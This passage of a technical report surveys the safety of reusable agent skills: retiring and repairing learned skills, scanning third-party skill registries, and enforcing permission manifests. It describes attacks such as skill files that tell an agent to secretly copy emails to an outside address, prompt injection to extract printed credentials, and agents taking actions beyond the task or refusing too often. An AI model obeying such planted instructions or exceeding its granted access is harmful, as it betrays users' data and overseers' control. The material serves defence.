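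Retiring skills seems to account for much of the drop in harmless tasks finished. Without retirement, the agent finished 60.7 percent of its harmless tasks and caused harm on 5.3 percent. One likely reason is that SafeEvolve marks every skill the agent retrieved for a harmful run. If a reminder run leaks a customer's file, SafeEvolve marks the harmless `read-ledger` skill as well as the skill that caused the leak, and it retires both after a second leak.

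### Replay and quarantine

SafeEvolve-UP adds checks to keep the useful parts of a skill. The deleter must preserve the skill's structure and its harmless steps. SafeEvolve-UP then repeats a small set of harmless tasks with the edited skill, and replaces the original only if the skill's usefulness stays at or above a set limit. If the edited skill fails this test, SafeEvolve-UP may quarantine the original. When a skill causes trouble later, SafeEvolve-UP first lowers it in the search ranking, then quarantines it, and retires it only if the evidence against it is strong.

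With these changes, the agent finished 52.0 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 53.3 percent without protection. Harm rose only from 4.0 to 5.3 percent, a difference of two tasks.

For the invoice skill, the deleter would probably cut the line about the customer file. Reminders would still work, but the agent might no longer be able to settle disputes. If the harmless tasks include a dispute, the replay will reveal this problem. The firm could then keep the old version in quarantine while somebody writes a better line, such as "attach only the disputed invoice and its payments". The deleter can't write that line because it is only allowed to remove or narrow text.

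### What the critic can miss

The critic looks for unsafe instructions and doesn't penalise a skill just for lacking a safeguard. Suppose the invoice skill never tells the agent to check that an email address belongs to the customer. No sentence in it is unsafe, so the critic will probably pass it, and the deleter couldn't add the check anyway. The critic can detect the omission if the skill's history shows that a revision removed the check. But earlier versions may never have included it, so a person should still review new skills for missing steps.

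A flawed skill can also stay in use after the critic finds the flaw. If the deleter can't repair a skill with a risk score of 0.5, the skill enters the library and stays until it causes harm twice or proves useless. For a skill that sends a batch of reminders each week, that could mean two batches of leaked files. The harm also has to be noticed. In the opening example, the verifier recorded the leak as a success, so the skill would have gained usefulness and received no mark. A firm that handles private data should keep a high-risk skill out of use from the start.

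Some skills are safe in one situation and unsafe in another. For example, attaching a customer's file is reasonable when the recipient is the firm's own accountant, but may not be when it is someone else. Shao and colleagues suggest that a model should judge whether a saved tool is safe for the new task each time an agent reuses it, in addition to scanning new tools. They did not test this. SafeEvolve ranks skills again when an agent reuses them, but does not check them against the new request.

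Saved experience can make an agent less safe even when it contains no unsafe instructions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents learn only from harmless tasks and then asked them to do harmful things in a web browser. GPT-4o complied with 50 percent of the requests, up from 37 percent before it had any experience, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 23 percent, up from 17. In a related test, lengthening the prompt by the same amount without the saved experience had almost no effect. The saved notes described how to finish a task but rarely when to stop. Deleting unsafe instructions would not help, because the notes contained none. Saving examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often.

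The critic also reads only one skill at a time, so it can miss risks that arise when skills are combined. Suppose one skill saves staff notes in each customer's folder, and another attaches that folder to reminders. Each could pass alone, but together they leak the notes. In *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026), attacks that moved data or capabilities between skills almost never succeeded when each skill ran alone, but succeeded more than 33 percent of the time when the skills ran together. Automated checks of combinations produce many false alarms. In *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), only about one in five of the risks that a scanner flagged in pairs of skills held up under human-led review. In the same study, agents complied with risky requests most often when they had no skills installed, so safety depends on the model's own judgment as well as on the combination of skills.

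The critic and the judge of finished tasks can also disagree about what is unsafe. With EvoSkill on OpenClaw, 28.0 percent of new-session tasks ended in harm, but only 25.3 percent involved retrieving a skill that the judging model rated unsafe. At least two harmful runs therefore had no recorded retrieval of an unsafe skill. Either a retrieval went unrecorded, or the agent did harm after reading skills that looked safe. Reviewers therefore need to check what the agent did as well as the text of its skills.

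Removing the original skill may not be enough, because its unsafe step can survive in other skills. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *EVOMAL* that copies an agent wrote itself could stay in the library and keep spreading after the original bad skill was gone. Chen and colleagues reviewed research on self-improving agents and found little evidence on how to repair skills derived from a bad one, or on whether the harm returns once the agent resumes learning.

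If the firm discovers the leaked customer files, it should therefore quarantine the invoice skill and use its provenance records to find every skill derived from the bad version or written from a run that used it. It should quarantine those skills too until someone has checked them. The firm should also mark the original practice run as a failure in the archive. Otherwise, the next model that reads it may write the same line again.

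## Checking skills written by other people

Suppose the firm wants to attach a PDF of each unpaid invoice to its reminders, and an employee finds a skill for this in a public registry. Importing it would save the work of practising and writing one. But the firm doesn't know how the skill was developed, and its author may be careless or dishonest.

### Code that runs and text that the agent obeys

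An imported skill can do harm through its scripts, which usually run with all the access of the user who installed it, or through the written instructions that the agent follows. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill with written instructions for the agent to send a hidden copy of every message to an outside address, without asking or telling the user. These instructions were in plain English, so a scan for malicious code would not recognise them as harmful.

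Companies usually check third-party software by comparing its version numbers with public lists of known flaws. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this check on all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, a large public registry. Only 3,128 skills had dependencies whose versions the check could determine. About half of those (1,555) relied on a version with a known flaw, but input from the agent could reach the flawed function in only 47. The skills' own code was a bigger problem. In 315 skills, text that the agent passed to a script could run as a command. If the PDF skill had this fault, an attacker could hide a command in a customer's name.

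A dependency check also doesn't cover SKILL.md. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 skills contain risky installation instructions in that file, such as downloading a script and running it immediately, compared with about 40 in separate installer files. The harness doesn't run those installers automatically, but the agent may follow the instructions in SKILL.md.

Defences against prompt injection have the opposite weakness, because they judge text and are not designed to analyse code. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested five dependency scanners and six prompt injection defences on malicious skills. No combination could analyse how a skill's text and code relate. This matters because a script that uploads files may be legitimate in a backup tool, but is probably theft in a skill described only as making PDFs. Some of the tools that caught many malicious skills also flagged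 almost all harmless ones, in one case 3,979 of 4,000.

### What the registry studies counted

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. Its tool, SkillScan, used fixed rules and ready-made text classifiers to select 12,847 skills for closer inspection. A language model then classified 8,126 of these as vulnerable, or 26.1 percent of all the skills examined. SkillScan never ran the skills. Its 14 patterns range from hidden instructions to a dependency without a fixed version, so the 26.1 percent includes malicious skills, careless mistakes and practices that are merely risky.

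*Do Not Mention This to the User* studied 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces a month later, but looked only for malicious ones. Rules and a language model picked out 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one in a container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its file and network activity. Of the candidates, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two reviewers compared each one's behaviour with its documentation and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of all the skills studied. One publisher was responsible for 85 of the malicious skills.

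The true number is probably higher, because each trial lasted no more than 60 seconds. When the researchers re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 93 percent contained triggers that had not activated in that time. The trials were too short to show whether those triggers would do anything malicious.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, randomly sampled 17,022 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP. They filtered these to 3,156 and ran each with fake credentials, both on normal work and with a malicious instruction hidden in the content the skill read. After a manual review, they concluded that 520 skills (3.1 percent of the original sample) leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 by design.

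Debug messages accounted for 73.5 percent of the issues in the careless group. A developer prints a password or token to check that the code works, then forgets to remove the line. The harness gives the model whatever a script prints, so an attacker can later use prompt injection to try to make the model reveal the password or token.

Estimates of how common such messages are differ widely. Chen and colleagues found exposed information of this kind in 352 skills, or 2.1 percent of their sample. On ClawHub, Li and colleagues confirmed 22 skills that print a real secret and estimated about 125 more, together 0.3 percent. Li and colleagues read the code without running it, which misses secrets that appear only at run time. Chen and colleagues also seem to have counted a wider range of sensitive output, and the two registries may differ.

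Scanners often disagree about which skills to flag. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills for *Context Matters* and found that the share flagged ranged from 3.8 to 41.9 percent, depending on the scanner and marketplace. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 by all five.

The rates differ mainly because "flagged", "vulnerable" and "malicious" mean different things. A flagged skill has set off an alert in a tool. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that could lead to harm, even if its author is honest. A malicious skill is one whose author meant to do harm, and establishing that intent takes much more evidence.

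| Study | What it counted | Evidence | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Flagged skills | An alert from one scanner | 3.8–41.9% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | Vulnerable skills | A model's reading of the skill | 26.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Skills that leak credentials | A sandbox run and human review | 3.1% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Malicious skills | A sandbox run and human review | 0.16% |

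Holzbauer and colleagues also tested how many alerts still seemed justified in context. They took skills that two tools had flagged and had a model compare each one with the project it came from. For example, a script that scans a network looks alarming alone but makes sense in a project about network monitoring. Of 2,887 cases, only 15 (0.52 percent) remained suspicious.

This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but the exact figure is less reliable. The model saw only short extracts from each project, and an attacker could write a convincing project around a malicious skill. Two people checked 18 of the projects and found them all harmless, but a sample that small is still compatible with up to about 15 percent of the projects being harmful. The test also left out ClawHub, where the best-known attack took place.

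### ClawHavoc

The ClawHavoc campaign, which planted malicious skills on ClawHub, came to light at the start of February 2026. Koi Research audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from ClawHavoc, according to *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026). *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a March statement by Cisco that the campaign had planted more than 800 skills, roughly 20 percent of the registry. At 20 percent, the registry would have held about 4,000 skills, but Holzbauer and colleagues counted 18,412 on ClawHub that month, so the share was probably closer to 4 percent.

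Guo and colleagues collected 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, and 86.3 percent of them told the user or agent to install a fake "required" program first. Two accounts had published 81 percent of the collection. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) also found that malicious installers were the largest group among skills with a harmless cover story. An installer can do its damage before the user gives the agent any task, so the firm has to review a skill before installing it. The firm should also refuse any extra program it can't get from the program's official source.

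### How accurate scanners are

A scanner can miss harmful skills or flag harmless ones. The firm needs both error rates to judge a scanner, because one that flags every skill would never miss a harmful one.

Two researchers hand-labelled the 200 skills used to test SkillScan. Hou and Yang's SkillSieve works in stages to save money. Fixed rules dismiss about 86 percent of skills, a language model checks the rest using four questions, and three other models vote on those that still look dangerous. Ou and colleagues designed SkillLite for small models that a firm can run on its own computers. The figures for Sentry Skill Scanner, which uses a language model, and VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, come from Guo and colleagues.

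| Scanner | Test set | Harmful skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScan | 200 skills, 63 vulnerable | 17.5% | 5.8% |
| SkillSieve | 390 skills, 55 malicious | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| SkillLite | 456 skills, 157 malicious | 26.3% | 4.8% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner | 7,944 skills, 3,944 malicious | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| VirusTotal | The same 7,944 skills | 78.4% | 0.1% |

The rows can't be ranked fairly because the test sets differ. When Guo and colleagues counted only real malicious skills, not ones they had generated, VirusTotal's detection rate rose by 66 percentage points, moving it from near the bottom to the top. Most of the real skills came from a few campaigns, so a tool could do well by recognising those campaigns. SkillScan is also the name of a different tool, which caught every malicious skill in Hou and Yang's test but flagged 92 percent of the harmless ones.

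The money and time needed to check a skill are rarely an obstacle. SkillSieve costs about 0.6 cents per skill on average, and about 4 cents when the check needs a language model. Comparing a skill with its project, as Holzbauer and colleagues do, costs about a cent. SkillLite took 19 to 29 seconds per skill.

Most alerts will still be wrong if malicious skills are rare. Let m be the share of skills that are malicious, d the share of those that the scanner detects, and f the share of harmless skills that it flags. The share of alerts that are correct is then:

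m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

SkillSieve was tested on a set where one skill in seven was malicious, and 91 percent of its alerts were correct. If only 0.16 percent of skills are malicious, as in the study of 98,380 skills, about 9 percent of its alerts would be correct at the same error rates. At that rate, in a registry of 100,000 skills, SkillSieve would catch about 151 of the 160 malicious ones and flag about 1,500 harmless ones.

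A marketplace may struggle to review so many false alarms, but a small firm can cope. If it imports one skill a month, a scanner as sensitive as Sentry's would cause about three unnecessary reviews a year, which is little extra work for missing fewer malicious skills. The firm should first test the scanner on skills it already trusts and on known malicious samples kept in a sandbox.

### A review procedure

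For the PDF skill, the firm could go through these steps:

1. Identify the source. Find the original project and compare the registry's copy with it line by line. One malicious skill in the study of 98,380 was a near-exact copy of an honest one, with three lines added to 484.
2. Fix the version. Save the whole package, record its content hash, and have the harness load only that copy.
3. Read the text and code together. List every file, address and password that the skill uses, and ask why a PDF converter would need each one. In Chen and colleagues' study, 76.3 percent of the leaking skills could be recognised only by reading both. Instructions to hide something from the user or skip an approval are reason enough to reject the skill. If a model does the reading, it should have no tools, because the text may contain instructions aimed at it.
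4. Run the skill in a sandbox with fake data. Give it invented invoices, including one with a hidden instruction, and passwords that contain a unique marker. Then search the printed output, files and outgoing traffic for the marker. Some trials should last much longer than a minute and use different dates, in case the skill is waiting for something.
5. Compare what the skill did with what it says it does. Of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, 115 had abilities that their documentation didn't reveal, most often a connection to an undisclosed address. A PDF converter that contacts an unexplained address should fail, even if it sends nothing sensitive during the trial.
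6. Forbid instructions that the skill would fetch later from a remote address. The owner of that address can replace them at any time, and SkillSieve's static checks can't detect content that arrives only at run time. The firm should copy any text the skill needs into the package and review it there, or reject the skill.

If the PDF skill passes, the firm still has to run the ordinary admission test on it, since a safe skill may be useless. The list from step 3 will also help the firm decide what access to give the skill.

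### Combinations and later changes

This procedure examines one package at a time, as the scanners do, so it can miss harm that arises only when skills run together. The firm should also test the new skill alongside those it will work with, and check the outcome of the whole job. It can't test every combination thoroughly, because a library of 12 skills already has 66 possible pairs and a thirteenth skill adds 12 more. Loading only the skills a job needs makes the job safer and easier to check. If a reminder run loads only the invoice skill, `read-ledger` and the PDF skill, there are three pairs to test.

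A skill can also change after the firm has reviewed it. Its author may update it, or someone else may gain control of the place it comes from. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to seven abandoned projects that a stranger could have taken over. One of these skills had more than 2,000 downloads. Its saved copy protects the firm from such changes, as long as the firm treats every update as a new import and reviews it again.

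The firm may then miss security fixes, but skill authors rarely make them. Six months after their first scan, Li and colleagues found that 55 percent of the skills with vulnerable dependencies had a new version. Yet authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7 percent of the cases that the researchers could check.

Fixing or removing a skill at its source doesn't fix or remove every copy. Chen and colleagues found that passwords deleted from original projects survived in more than 50 independent copies. They also traced one malicious program to 330 files, under 15 different skill names. When the firm learns that a skill is malicious, it should therefore search its library for the same content under other names and quarantine every match. It should also replace any password that the skill could have read, because a stolen password still works after the skill is deleted.

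## Limiting what a skill may do

Reviews and scans miss some harmful skills, and an agent can misuse a sound one. A firm therefore needs limits that still hold when a skill's text is harmful or the agent's judgment fails.

### What a loaded skill can reach

By default, an agent keeps all its existing access when it follows a skill. If it can run shell commands and read the firm's password file, it can still do both while following the PDF skill. Installing the skill lets its author direct how the agent uses that access, even though it adds no new access.

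The SKILL.md format has an optional `allowed-tools` field. In Claude Code, this field lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user first. Despite its name, it does not stop the agent from calling other tools.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared what skill authors declare in this field with what their skills can do. The researchers used a model to infer the abilities of 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP. Half could run shell commands, 35 percent could read files, 31 percent could write files, 31 percent could send data over the network, and 13 percent could access credentials. About one in ten combined access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

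Almost none of this was visible to someone installing the skill. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools. Of those, 59 percent left out something the skill could do, 39 percent listed something it didn't need (some did both), and 22 percent were accurate. Authors can't declare access to credentials, because the header field has no term for it. Phone apps usually ask for too much instead. A phone blocks whatever an app hasn't requested, whereas a skill's author loses nothing by leaving a permission out.

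The figures for what skills can do are less certain than those for what they declare. In a single sandbox run, only about one skill in twelve used a shell. Some of the researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outsider has evaluated it. But the low number of declarations comes from a simple count, which doesn't depend on the scanner's accuracy.

### Capabilities and confinement

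Most programs can use anything the person running them can. Under capability-based security, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966, a program instead starts with no access and receives a list of specific permissions, called capabilities.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, applies the idea to skills. A capability is a pair (r, ℓ), where r is a type of resource, such as files, the network, the shell or a database, and ℓ is a level of access. The levels are none < read < write < admin. Let Cap(s) be the set of capabilities that skill s declares, and let an action a require level ℓ on resource r. The harness then applies this rule:

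allow a only if Cap(s) contains some (r, ℓ′) with ℓ ≤ ℓ′

Suppose the invoice skill declares (database, read). The agent can look up an invoice, but the harness blocks it from marking the invoice as paid, because that requires (database, write).

The confinement guarantee is that no action taken under a skill ever exceeds the skill's declared capabilities. It depends on four assumptions:

- The skill has no access apart from its declared capabilities.
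- Neither the skill nor the agent can forge a capability.
- The harness checks every action, including those of the skill's scripts.
- Nothing can break out of the sandbox.

Given these assumptions, the proof is short, because the harness would have blocked any action outside the set. It is harder to build a system that satisfies them. The third assumption fails if the harness checks the command that starts a script but not what the script then does, and the sandbox escapes of July 2026 show that the last assumption can fail too.

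Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, inspects a skill before installation. Enforcing these limits while the skill runs is a design for future work. The tool infers what a skill needs from patterns in its files. For example, a web address implies network access. If the inferred needs fit within the declared capabilities, a second theorem guarantees that the skill's code stays within them too, but only for behaviour that the patterns cover. They may miss a script that assembles a web address while running. On 540 generated test skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Twelve of the 20 it missed relied on deceptive names, which can't be recognised from a skill's contents alone.

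The larger problem is that even a perfectly confined skill can do harm through permitted actions. Broad capabilities make this worse. In Bhardwaj's scheme, for example, (network, write) lets a skill send a reminder to a customer and also upload the whole customer list to a stranger.

### SkillGuard

SkillGuard, a system that Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, built and tested, enforces permissions while the agent works. It has four parts:

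1. Each skill comes with a manifest, a machine-readable list of the permissions it needs. An entry can carry conditions, such as a folder that file access must stay within.
2. Before each tool call, SkillGuard translates the call into a standard permission. Different agents have different names for the same tool, so the translation lets one manifest work for all of them.
3. For sensitive permissions, SkillGuard asks the user to allow the action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Allowing it for the session doesn't loosen the entry's conditions.
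4. SkillGuard then lets the call through or blocks it.

Shell commands need an extra step because a single command can read files, install software and contact a server. SkillGuard uses a separate model to read the command and any scripts it refers to, and to list the permissions they need. In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The model found that the backup script sent the document to an outside server. The skill's manifest didn't include permission to post data to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

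Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on three agents, using 50 skills with hidden attacks. SkillGuard reduced the success rate from 35.3 to 20.7 percent for attacks that looked like normal steps, and from 36.7 to 18.0 percent for blunt ones.

With SkillGuard, the agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, 80.6 percent instead of 87.1 percent. The whole drop came from Codex, which completed 32 of 41 tasks instead of 40. Manifests that omitted a permission the task needed probably caused some of these failures. The skills in this comparison also contained attacks, so the results don't show how often SkillGuard would interfere with a clean skill. Runs used 24.7 percent more tokens on average. Codex took nearly twice as long, while Claude Code finished sooner because it tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked something.

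The experiment may understate how much protection manifests give, because the test automatically approved every request that the manifest covered, and a careful user might have refused some. But the researchers wrote the manifests themselves from the clean versions of the skills, whereas a malicious author would include everything the attack needed. The firm should therefore write or review the manifest of any skill it imports.

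Some attacks got through because the skills' permissions were broad. One altered email skill contained an instruction to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. The manifest already allowed the skill to send email, so SkillGuard had no basis for blocking it. Another attack replaced politically sensitive words in a document, which takes the same permissions as any other edit.

### SkillScope

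An action can be within a skill's permissions and still have nothing to do with the current task. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that tracks hours of focused work. When a user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill's instructions also include sending the report to someone on Telegram and collecting the computer's network settings and command history.

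SkillScope treats an action as excessive if the user didn't authorise it or the task doesn't need it. It first maps the steps in a skill's instructions and scripts and picks out suspicious ones. A model then writes requests that should lead the agent to each suspicious step. SkillScope runs each request twice in a sandbox, once normally and once with the step removed. Another model judges whether the request authorised the step and whether the run without it still achieved the user's goal.

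On 200 skills that people had labelled, SkillScope correctly flagged 95 of the 100 that had excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 that had none. It found excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or nearly 10 percent.

The test of need is reliable only if its requests and data include cases where the access matters. If nobody in the practice ledger has made a part-payment, the agent will write the same reminders whether or not it opens the payments sheet, so the lookup will seem unnecessary. With real data, removing the lookup would make the agent once again demand £900 from a customer who owes £500. The ledgers for this test therefore need the same awkward cases as those for the admission test.

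SkillScope rewrites a skill to add conditions, so that the agent takes a potentially excessive action only when a request calls for it. This cut the cases of excessive action from 472 to 54, and the agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. When the researchers removed the actions instead, it completed only 144. The tasks appear to be the same ones that SkillScope used to write the conditions, so results may be worse on new requests.

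These conditions are mostly sentences in SKILL.md, and nothing forces the agent to obey them. Of 95 rewritten skills, 13 still led to excessive actions, sometimes because the agent overlooked the new condition in a long text. An attacker's instruction could presumably also override a condition. A firm could get more from SkillScope by using its findings to shorten the manifest, which the harness can enforce. The analysis uses about 47,000 tokens per skill and needs repeating only when the skill changes.

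### Fixed permissions or permissions for each task

A fixed manifest has to cover every task the skill might do, so it usually allows more than the agent needs. Permissions set for each task can be much narrower, but a person or a program has to work them out correctly every time.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured both sides of this trade-off with office tasks at a fictional company. The baseline was an agent with all 15 available permissions, with the more dangerous ones weighted more heavily. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9 percent of this weighted access. Adding a small model that predicted which permissions each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4 percent.

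However, the small model withheld at least one necessary permission on 21 percent of the tasks, compared with 11 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku granted unnecessary permissions more often, on 42 percent of tasks compared with 23 percent for the small model. Neither met the standard Noyan had set in advance, which was to withhold necessary permissions on fewer than 10 percent of tasks. A fixed rule worked better for some decisions. When Noyan simulated using a list of approved cases to decide on external email, the share of tasks missing a necessary permission fell from 21 to 18 percent for the small model.

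Conseca, which has a model write a new permission policy for each task, has had similar problems. *MetaPermit* (2026) reports that it completed only 60 percent of 20 Linux tasks. The policy can be wrong whenever the model misunderstands the task.

Gao, Liu and He (2026), in *RuntimeTickets*, tested narrower limits on malicious skills that tried to send data out. For each task, a program outside the agent checked every outgoing message against three conditions:

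- The recipient is the one named in the task.
- The contents pass a check for what the task should deliver.
- The total sent so far, including this message, is within the task's limit.

A fixed list of approved destinations let through 75 percent of the attempted attacks, including some that sent stolen data to the task's own recipient. SkillGuard also let through attacks of that kind. The three conditions stopped every attack and blocked no harmless skill, which shows that precise limits work. But Gao and colleagues had specified the correct recipient, contents and limit for each task beforehand, so the result doesn't show whether a model could write such limits for an ordinary request.

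*Trident* (2026) describes a compromise in which people write a fixed outer limit on the agent's access and a set of rule templates. For each task, a model chooses templates and can make them stricter, but it can't loosen them or write new ones. If a user asks the agent to pay a supplier "at most $2,500", the model can lower the payment limit to that sum. A mistake by the model could still block useful work or leave a rule too loose for the task, but it couldn't give the agent access beyond the outer limit.

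### A manifest for the invoice skill

The invoice skill's work is regular enough for the firm to write the outer limit by hand:

```
skill: send-overdue-reminders
version: 1.2.0
default: deny

allow:
  read: ledger, payments, contacts
  run: scripts/balances.py (no network, no file writes)
  send_email:
    through: mail-proxy
    recipients: addresses in the customer table
    max_messages_per_day: 20

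deny:
  shell
  all other network access
  changes to any sheet
```

The customer table is the list of addresses in the contacts sheet. The harness runs the one approved script itself, so the agent doesn't need a shell. The proxy prevents the agent from accessing the mail account's password. The `deny` lines repeat the default in case someone loosens it later.

The proxy has to read the customer table directly, because a hijacked agent could add an address to any list it supplied. The ban on changing sheets matters for the same reason. If customers can change their own addresses through a web form, the firm also has to secure the form.

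These checks give the following results for three possible actions:

| Action | Result of the checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Email Bexley Print a reminder for the £500 it owes | The address is in the customer table, and this is the seventh message of the day | Allowed |
| Email the customer list to an address hidden in a ledger note | The address is not in the customer table | Blocked |
| Email Bexley a reminder that also lists another customer's debts | The address is in the customer table, and this is the eighth message of the day | Allowed, but harmful |

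After the second action fails, the agent might try to upload the list with a shell command or a web request, but the manifest allows neither. The agent could still put the list in a message to a real customer, which is the weakness the third action exposes.

The firm can prevent the third action by not letting the agent write the emails. The agent would give the proxy only a customer number, and the proxy would fill in a fixed template with that customer's invoices and balance. This is stricter than checking a finished message, because the agent can't add anything. It also prevents wrong sums, unless the ledger or the calculation is wrong.

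The harness can also narrow the list of recipients for each run. If 12 of the 300 customers in the table have overdue invoices, a simple program can identify those 12 and allow one message to each. Unlike the systems Noyan tested, the program needs no model to interpret the request.

The agent could still do some harm, such as reminding a customer who has disputed the bill, if the dispute appears only in a note that the agent misreads. The daily limit keeps a serious fault from reaching more than 20 customers before the next day, and a person can approve the messages while the skill is new. The limit will sometimes delay legitimate work too. If 25 customers are overdue, the last five reminders have to wait, and the skill should report them as postponed.

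### When one skill calls another

The invoice skill uses `read-ledger` to open the sheets. Suppose `read-ledger` can also open the firm's payroll, because other skills need payroll data. If `read-ledger` keeps all its permissions when the invoice skill calls it, an instruction hidden in a customer's note could lead the agent to fetch the payroll. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little access gets a program with more access to act for them.

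The standard remedy is to let permissions shrink but never grow as one skill calls another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that receives only the job of summarising something, and so should not inherit permission to change files. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows a call only the permissions that every link in the chain has. For a chain of skills s₁ to s_k, these are:

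Cap(s₁) ∩ Cap(s₂) ∩ … ∩ Cap(s_k)

When the invoice skill calls `read-ledger`, the call can read the ledger, payments and contacts sheets. It loses access to the payroll because the invoice skill has no permission to read it.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a chain of calls, however long, can't add permissions if no single call does. The proof assumes that the system verifies permissions at every step, so the guarantee fails if even one call goes unchecked.

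*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same rule to the purpose of the work, the kinds of data, the permitted destinations and the number of further calls. In its example, one agent may send a confidential contract summary to the user or to an internal system. That agent can hand the formatting to a second agent that may send the result only to the user. If the first agent tries to add an outside web address to the second agent's permitted destinations, the system rejects the handover before the second agent starts.

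A practical drawback of the rule is that the calling skill needs every permission its helpers use. The PDF skill has to write a file, but the invoice skill can't write any, so the call would fail. The firm would have to let the invoice skill write to one temporary folder and let the proxy attach files from there. If the firm added permissions like these for every new helper, the manifest could end up as broad as the access it was meant to limit.

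Reducing each skill's permissions also fails to protect data when skills run one after the other. If the agent reads staff notes under one skill and then sends email under another, the notes are still in its context when it writes the message. SkillGuard checks actions against a single list of permissions for the session, so loading both skills would probably allow both actions throughout. *When Safe Skills Collide* lists ten forbidden combinations, including file reading with outgoing network access. It is safer to run the first skill in a separate session that returns only the facts the second one needs, such as whether an invoice is in dispute.

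One skill can also mislead the agent as it follows another, even if no permission passes between them. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* describes how an approval or audit result from one skill can influence what the agent does under the next. If an address-checking skill labels a false address "verified", the agent may add it to the customer table while following a skill for updating contacts. The invoice skill would then email invoices to that address without breaking any rule. The contacts skill should therefore require the firm's own evidence of a change of address and ignore the label.

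Approval of a skill should cover the exact versions of everything it calls. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes checking, at the time of each action, that the skill and all its dependencies are still the approved versions. If someone updates `read-ledger`, which the invoice skill calls, the invoice skill's files and content hash stay the same, but the agent will behave differently. The firm should suspend the invoice skill's permissions until the new combination has passed its tests.

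## Releasing a skill into real use

The invoice skill has passed its tests, and its manifest limits what the agent can do while following it. But nearly all the evidence for it comes from a sandbox, where the ledger is made up and nobody reads the emails.

Real services change in ways that a sandbox doesn't. A mail provider may start rejecting messages it used to accept, and Anthropic warns that a remote tool's behavior can change at any time after a company has approved it. Real customers also respond, unlike the fake mailbox. One may pay an hour after the agent has read the ledger, and another may answer the reminder with a complaint. Mistakes last longer too. Resetting the sandbox erases a demand for the wrong sum, but a real customer may pay it. The practice ledger also contains only the hostile notes the firm thought of, while a real attacker can see what fails and try something else.

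### Robot skills on real hardware

Researchers have measured the gap between simulated and real-world performance most clearly in robotics, where they can run the same program in a simulator and on a physical robot and count the failures in each.

*Lifelong Robot Library Learning* (Tziafas and Kasaei, 2024) describes an early robot skill library. A language model practises in a simulator by writing short programs that move a robot arm, and turns recurring pieces of them into functions. For each practice task, it also writes a check that a run must pass to count as a success. The check can read the exact positions of objects from the simulator, whereas a real robot has no such data and must rely on its cameras. The firm's verifier has a similar advantage in the sandbox, where the firm knows the right answers.

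Tziafas and Kasaei then tried the skills on a real two-armed robot with a set of 12 household objects. The robot carried out long rearrangement tasks without further adaptation. They report no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that transfer is possible. Most errors were collisions during movement and misidentifications of objects by the vision model.

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter admission test. When an agent repairs a failing robot program, it proposes the repair as a skill. A fresh agent then tries the original task with that skill from several starting layouts, and the skill enters the library only if this agent reproduces the success. The researchers chose three skills learned on a simulated robot and gave them to an agent programming a different, real robot.

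| Task on the real robot | Successes without the skill | Successes with the skill | Tokens without the skill | Tokens with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 million | 5.1 million |
| Lift a soda can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Open or push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 million | 81.7 million |

The skills saved a great deal of work, but the robot never ran them unchanged. The agent used them as advice for writing new programs, which it then debugged on the hardware. Even after debugging, the drawer program failed in 9 of 20 trials. The trials measured only how reliable each finished program was, not how often the agent would write one as good. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that real use still requires reliable ways to detect success, reset the scene safely and monitor safety.

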